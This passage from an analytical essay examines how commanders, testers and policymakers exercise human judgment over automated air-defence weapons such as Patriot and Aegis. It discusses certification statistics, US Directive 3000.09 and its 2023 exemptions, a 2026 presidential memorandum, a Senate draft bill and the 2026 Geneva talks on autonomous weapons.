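For a Patriot battery, an advance control directive might permit automatic fire at ballistic missiles heading for the base between midnight and 4 a.m., but forbid it near the runway. It might also cancel the permission if the data link or the IFF equipment fails. Aegis crews already write something similar in their pre-set engagement rules. The directive would add a record of who approved the rules and what that person knew at the time.

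The medical comparison also shows how instructions written in advance can go wrong. Angela Fagerlin and Carl Schneider argued in *Enough* (2004) that living wills, a common kind of advance care directive, mostly fail because people don't know what they will want in an illness they have never had, they describe their wishes too vaguely, and the document often isn't at hand when doctors need it. A commander writing rules for an attack that hasn't happened also has the first two problems. Software reliably has the rules at hand but applies them literally, whereas a doctor can ask what the patient meant.

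The comparison is weakest on consent, because patients accept a risk to their own bodies, while a commander accepts one on behalf of pilots and passengers who never read the directive. An advance control directive can therefore establish who is responsible for a shot, but it can't make the shot acceptable to the people it endangers. The commander would need good reasons to think the risk is low for that.

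### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former U.S. Navy fighter pilot, thinks those reasons should come from testing. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings argued for "meaningful human certification" in place of meaningful human control. People make many mistakes under stress and time pressure, so requiring a person to approve or supervise each shot may make a weapon worse. Under this proposal, people would still make the strategic decision about what to attack, and engineers would have to prove through rigorous tests that the weapon could carry it out at least as well as a person. Cummings did not think the AI of the time was ready for this, because image recognition based on machine learning failed too easily in unfamiliar conditions.

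The accidents described earlier support the first half of the argument, because people approved most of the mistaken shots. The second half depends on how much testing is enough, and for rare errors the answer is a lot. If a system makes no mistakes in a series of independent trials, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below about 3 divided by the number of trials. So

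error-free trials needed = 3 ÷ highest acceptable error rate

Testers would need about 61,500 friendly flights without a mistake, 1.5 times as many as coalition aircraft flew in the whole war, to show that a system is better than Patriot was in 2003. Testers would need 1.35 million such flights to show an error rate below one in 450,000, the rate that would have cut fratricide to 1 percent of engagements in 2003.

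Engineers could get those numbers by running the software on live air traffic with the launchers disconnected. One battery tracking 200 flights a day would take more than 18 years to reach 1.35 million, but 60 batteries would take less than four months. Making the trials resemble war would be harder. Peacetime traffic contains few broken transponders, little jamming and nobody trying to fool the software. A single radar on a quiet day would not reproduce the conditions behind the interference that apparently created a false missile in 2003. Some of the evidence also stops applying whenever engineers change the classification software.

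Certification and advance directives depend on each other. A commander can't make an informed decision to switch on a system's automatic mode near an air route without knowing its error rate there. An error rate measured in one kind of airspace is also of little use unless someone limits the system to similar airspace.

### When conditions change after the settings are made

Suppose a commander closes the airspace around a base and permits automatic fire there. Six hours later the airport reopens, a helicopter brings in wounded soldiers, or an allied unit starts flying its own drones nearby. The settings were sensible when the commander chose them, but the system cannot detect that they no longer are.

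If relevant changes come at random, the chance that the settings still fit is

chance the settings still fit = e^(−time since the last review ÷ average time between changes)

Assuming one such change every 12 hours on average, the settings have a 92 percent chance of still fitting after an hour, 61 percent after six hours and 14 percent after a day. If the commander reviews them every hour, they are out of date about 4 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent if the review is daily. Many changes will be harmless, but a permission that expires by default is safer than one that lasts until somebody remembers to cancel it.

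If permission for automatic fire expires during an attack, the crew may discover this only when a missile gets through. A warning a few minutes beforehand would help, and so would a rule that permission can't expire while the system is tracking an incoming target.

People at the console are often the first to notice that conditions have changed, which is a good reason to keep a veto even when most of the judgment comes earlier. A mode veto works best here, because an operator who hears that the IFF equipment has failed can switch off automatic fire at once. On the Gettysburg, the people on watch didn't know about the IFF fault, so a rule that cancelled the permission would have worked only if the equipment had signaled the fault.

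### Was a shot that nobody could review ever authorized?

A more philosophical objection is that a person arguably can't authorize an act without being able to consider it and refuse. If an engagement is over before anyone can review it, the commander approved only a kind of act, not that particular one. Calling the shot "authorized" then hides the fact that no person decided on it.

Commanders have always approved kinds of acts in advance. An officer who orders sentries to fire on anyone climbing the fence doesn't review each shot, but the order still seems to authorize what the sentries do. Similarly, a commander who switches on automatic fire to intercept ballistic missiles seems to authorize the interception of one, since that is what the commander intended.

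The objection is much stronger when the software is wrong. A commander who permits automatic fire at missiles accepts a risk that the system will shoot at a friendly jet, but has not authorized that shot. Similarly, a health ministry that approves a vaccine accepts the risk of rare side effects. Accepting the risk can be responsible, but only if someone has estimated it and the commander has weighed it against the missiles the system will stop, rather than copying the last unit's settings.

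Review after the shot still protects the next aircraft. Before anyone can react to a mistake, the system will make about

further engagements = firing rate × time needed for review

If an automatic system engages one target every 10 seconds and officers need two minutes to recognize that the first shot was wrong, 12 more engagements follow. A commander could limit this by permitting, for example, five automatic engagements before a person has to renew the permission. That limit would add little risk when defending against the occasional cruise missile, but it would be reckless against a swarm of 50 drones.

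### Whose skill it would be

Choosing settings seems easier to learn than making a five-second veto, because crews have time to think and get better feedback. A crew could run its proposed settings on the day's air traffic without firing and see that evening which friendly flights would have matched. At 200 flights a day, the crew would get more practice in a month than a supervisor gets from a career of real vetoes. That meets Kahneman and Klein's condition of prompt, clear feedback for one kind of error, treating friendly flights as targets. Feedback on the other kind, letting real missiles through, would still have to come mostly from simulators.

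Console operators may not be the ones who develop this skill. An Aegis crew writes its own doctrine statements, which keeps more of the judgment close to the console. A Patriot battery works largely within limits that higher commanders set, so an operator who simply receives the settings gets little practice at anything except watching.

The practice of moral judgment also moves to the period before the attack. A commander who permits automatic fire near an air route is in effect deciding how many friendly lives to risk for each missile stopped. With hours to deliberate, the commander can make a choice in Aristotle's full sense, which requires deliberation. But the commander may be in a distant headquarters and may never have watched a track turn out to be an airliner. Vallor's doubt about supervisors who have never made the decisions they oversee therefore applies to commanders too.

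The obvious remedy is to have operators help write and test the settings, since they know which local tracks are erratic. Helping to write the rules should also make it easier for them to predict what the software will fire at and notice when it goes wrong. This is an inference from how people generally develop skills, because nobody seems to have tested it on air defense crews.

Keeping people in the job longer would also help. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its scattered drone efforts, and aims to have it working by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command's planners were to direct the services on career fields for robotics by December 4, 2026. Hawley complained that the Army moved Patriot soldiers on before they became proficient, and a permanent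 career field could reduce that problem. But the new command's mission is mainly to build and use drones, so missile crews may not benefit.

### What American policy requires

American policy already places most of the required judgment before the attack. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says this means that a person decides how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

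The directive's strictest safeguard is a senior review, in which three top officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and that the weapon will stop or prompt an operator for input if it can't finish an engagement within the intended time and area.

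Many of the systems described here are exempt from that review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks", the two situations in which an operator is least able to supervise. The Pentagon presumably reasoned that a ship under attack has no good alternative and that an incoming missile has nobody aboard, which is sound as long as the target really is a missile.

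The exemption grew when the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

| Exemption from senior review | 2012 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the weapon may defend | Manned bases, ships and vehicles | Bases, ships and vehicles with people present, and deployed drones and uncrewed vessels |
| Where the weapon may be | Aboard the ship or vehicle it defends | Aboard, or elsewhere on a network; it may also defend a base from a distance |
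| Kind of attack | Time-critical or saturation | The same for places with people; no such condition for drones and uncrewed vessels |
| What it may target | Anything except humans | "Materiel" |

Read literally, the 2023 text makes it easier to skip the review for a weapon that protects an uncrewed boat than for one that protects a crewed ship, because only the crewed ship must be under a time-critical or saturation attack. This may be a drafting accident, but it is odd, since shooting down a friendly jet would be much harder to justify to save an uncrewed boat than to save a crewed ship.

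The change from "humans" to "materiel" is less strict than it sounds, because the Pentagon's dictionary has long used "materiel" for military equipment in general, including aircraft. A fighter with a pilot aboard therefore seems to count as a materiel target. The 2012 wording probably allowed targeting one too, if "selecting humans as targets" meant aiming at individual people. Neither version makes clear whether a city counts as an installation, although defending cities is one of Patriot's main uses.

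The exemption also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon. A system bought to stop missiles is exempt even if it later shoots down an airliner by mistake. The reviewers whose job includes assessing risks to non-targets would never have examined it under this procedure.

Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing, a legal review and trained operators. Officials must also document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption. The 2023 version also requires displays that clearly show what the operator has to do and what the system will do by itself.

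An "operator-supervised" weapon must let its operator stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, but the directive sets no minimum time. A warship's weapon that gives its crew a 14-second window plainly meets the definition, while a tank's active protection system that fires in a third of a second meets it only if the crew's ability to switch the system off beforehand is enough.

Michael Horowitz, who was then responsible for the policy at the Pentagon, described the 2023 changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. He also noted that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. His description is fair for ordinary air defense, since Patriot and Phalanx qualified for the exemption both before and after the changes, but it understates the change for networks of weapons that protect drones.

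### An overdue revision

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterward. He did so in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the military's use of AI. Horowitz had explained the 2023 version partly by a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, so a yearly review is a big change.

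The memorandum calls for "controllable" systems but doesn't repeat the phrase about human judgment. It defines controllable as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system whose operator has a veto meets that definition, but so does one whose operator can act only after a wrong shot. The new directive could therefore weaken supervision considerably and still comply. The memorandum also orders, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI in national security, which Cummings would presumably welcome.

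A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent the Pentagon six questions. Gallego (2026) first asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons. He also asked whether enemies might use accidents to turn allies against hosting American forces, and how the Pentagon would keep enemies from manipulating hastily fielded weapons into shooting friends or civilians. His other questions were about safeguards for civilians in host countries, whether allies had received briefings, and who was responsible for limiting civilian harm.

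The questions about manipulation are the most relevant to judgment exercised in advance, because an enemy can exploit fixed settings as well as a crew's habits. An attacker who knows that a battery fires automatically at anything low and fast could try to make a friendly jet fly low and fast. If that worked, the battery would fire at the jet, even though the crew might have noticed the trick during the attack.

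The 90 days ended on September 3. No revised directive seems to have become public by early December. Vincent's December 2 report on the Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't mention one, though that is weak evidence. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defense committees of any change within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The notice need not be public, so a revision may exist that outsiders haven't seen. As far as the public record goes, the 2023 text still applies.

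The Pentagon has put pressure on officials who review counter-drone weapons. A September 28 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to treat delays in handling requests as operational risks (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo covers safety reviews, radio frequencies and software approvals. The corrected version of November 5 requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

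These memos apply to officials in offices, not to operators at consoles, and slow approvals can leave soldiers without protection. But if people are to exercise judgment before the attack, safety reviewers must be among them. A reviewer who holds back a doubtful weapon now creates a record of the risk of waiting. Unless someone also records the risk of approving too quickly, reviewers will learn to approve weapons despite their doubts.

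### The Senate's draft

Congress may put some of the policy into law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense bill with rules for autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would bar lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026).

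The draft defines that phrase in more detail than the directive does. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that weapons would have to let human operators supervise them and intervene in or end an engagement. They would also need a fail-safe for manual control and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement, so a future defense secretary couldn't abolish it by rewriting the directive. Liang doesn't mention any minimum time for the operator, such as the proposed five seconds.

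Two provisions would help answer questions that the public record leaves open. One would require the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If officials counted a mistaken shot that an operator stopped as a near miss, the repository could show how often vetoes work. The other, from a bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton, would require a study of how AI affects the retention of essential fighting skills. For air defense, that study would need to measure whether operators had those skills in the first place.

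The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions. Liang points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The cut would undermine certification more than any change in wording, because testers need a great many trials to find rare errors.

Liang thought the draft might not pass Congress. The House committee's version would have the Pentagon consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but would let it decide the details.

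### The Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the laws of war, recommended that governments ban two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand and predict, and those that target people. For all others, it recommended a combination of limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which forces use them. It also recommended "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

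The first three limits are decisions that commanders make before an attack, and the last preserves the veto, so the Red Cross doesn't treat earlier judgment as a substitute for supervision. Phalanx on a warship in the open sea meets nearly all of these recommendations, since it fires at missiles, at short range, for a short time and under supervision. A counter-drone gun beside an airport meets them less easily. The Red Cross suggests, for example, using autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians. Applied strictly, that limit would rule out automatic defense of a city, even though the defense is there to protect civilians. The limit is only an example, but the Red Cross gives no other way to weigh the civilians a defense protects against those it endangers.

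Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A working draft from May 2025 describes such a weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. The description is based on what the weapon can do, so it can include defensive systems. Patriot's automatic mode seems to qualify even when an operator is watching, because an operator who only watches hasn't intervened.

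Qualifying would not make Patriot illegal. The draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which governments could achieve partly by limiting targets, duration and area in advance. "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate levels". A government could argue that the control a commander exercised the day before is appropriate for a saturation attack. The wording would let countries keep their existing defenses, which probably made it easier to agree on, but it gives little guidance to an officer deciding how long a crew needs.

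The talks were supposed to produce a result at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Decisions there need the consent of all 128 member states. More than 100 governments wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting.

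The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on November 21 without a mandate for treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status they left open. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes the outcome as minimal. Løvold also blames the United States in the headline, but the article's account of the last night centers on Russia's objection.

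Campaigners said the delay would put civilians at risk. The immediate effect on missile defense is small, because even the governments that wanted a treaty were mostly worried about weapons that attack people and ground targets. The general law of war still requires commanders to take feasible precautions to verify what they are attacking, whether a person or a machine selects the target. Each government still decides how much verification is feasible in 14 seconds.
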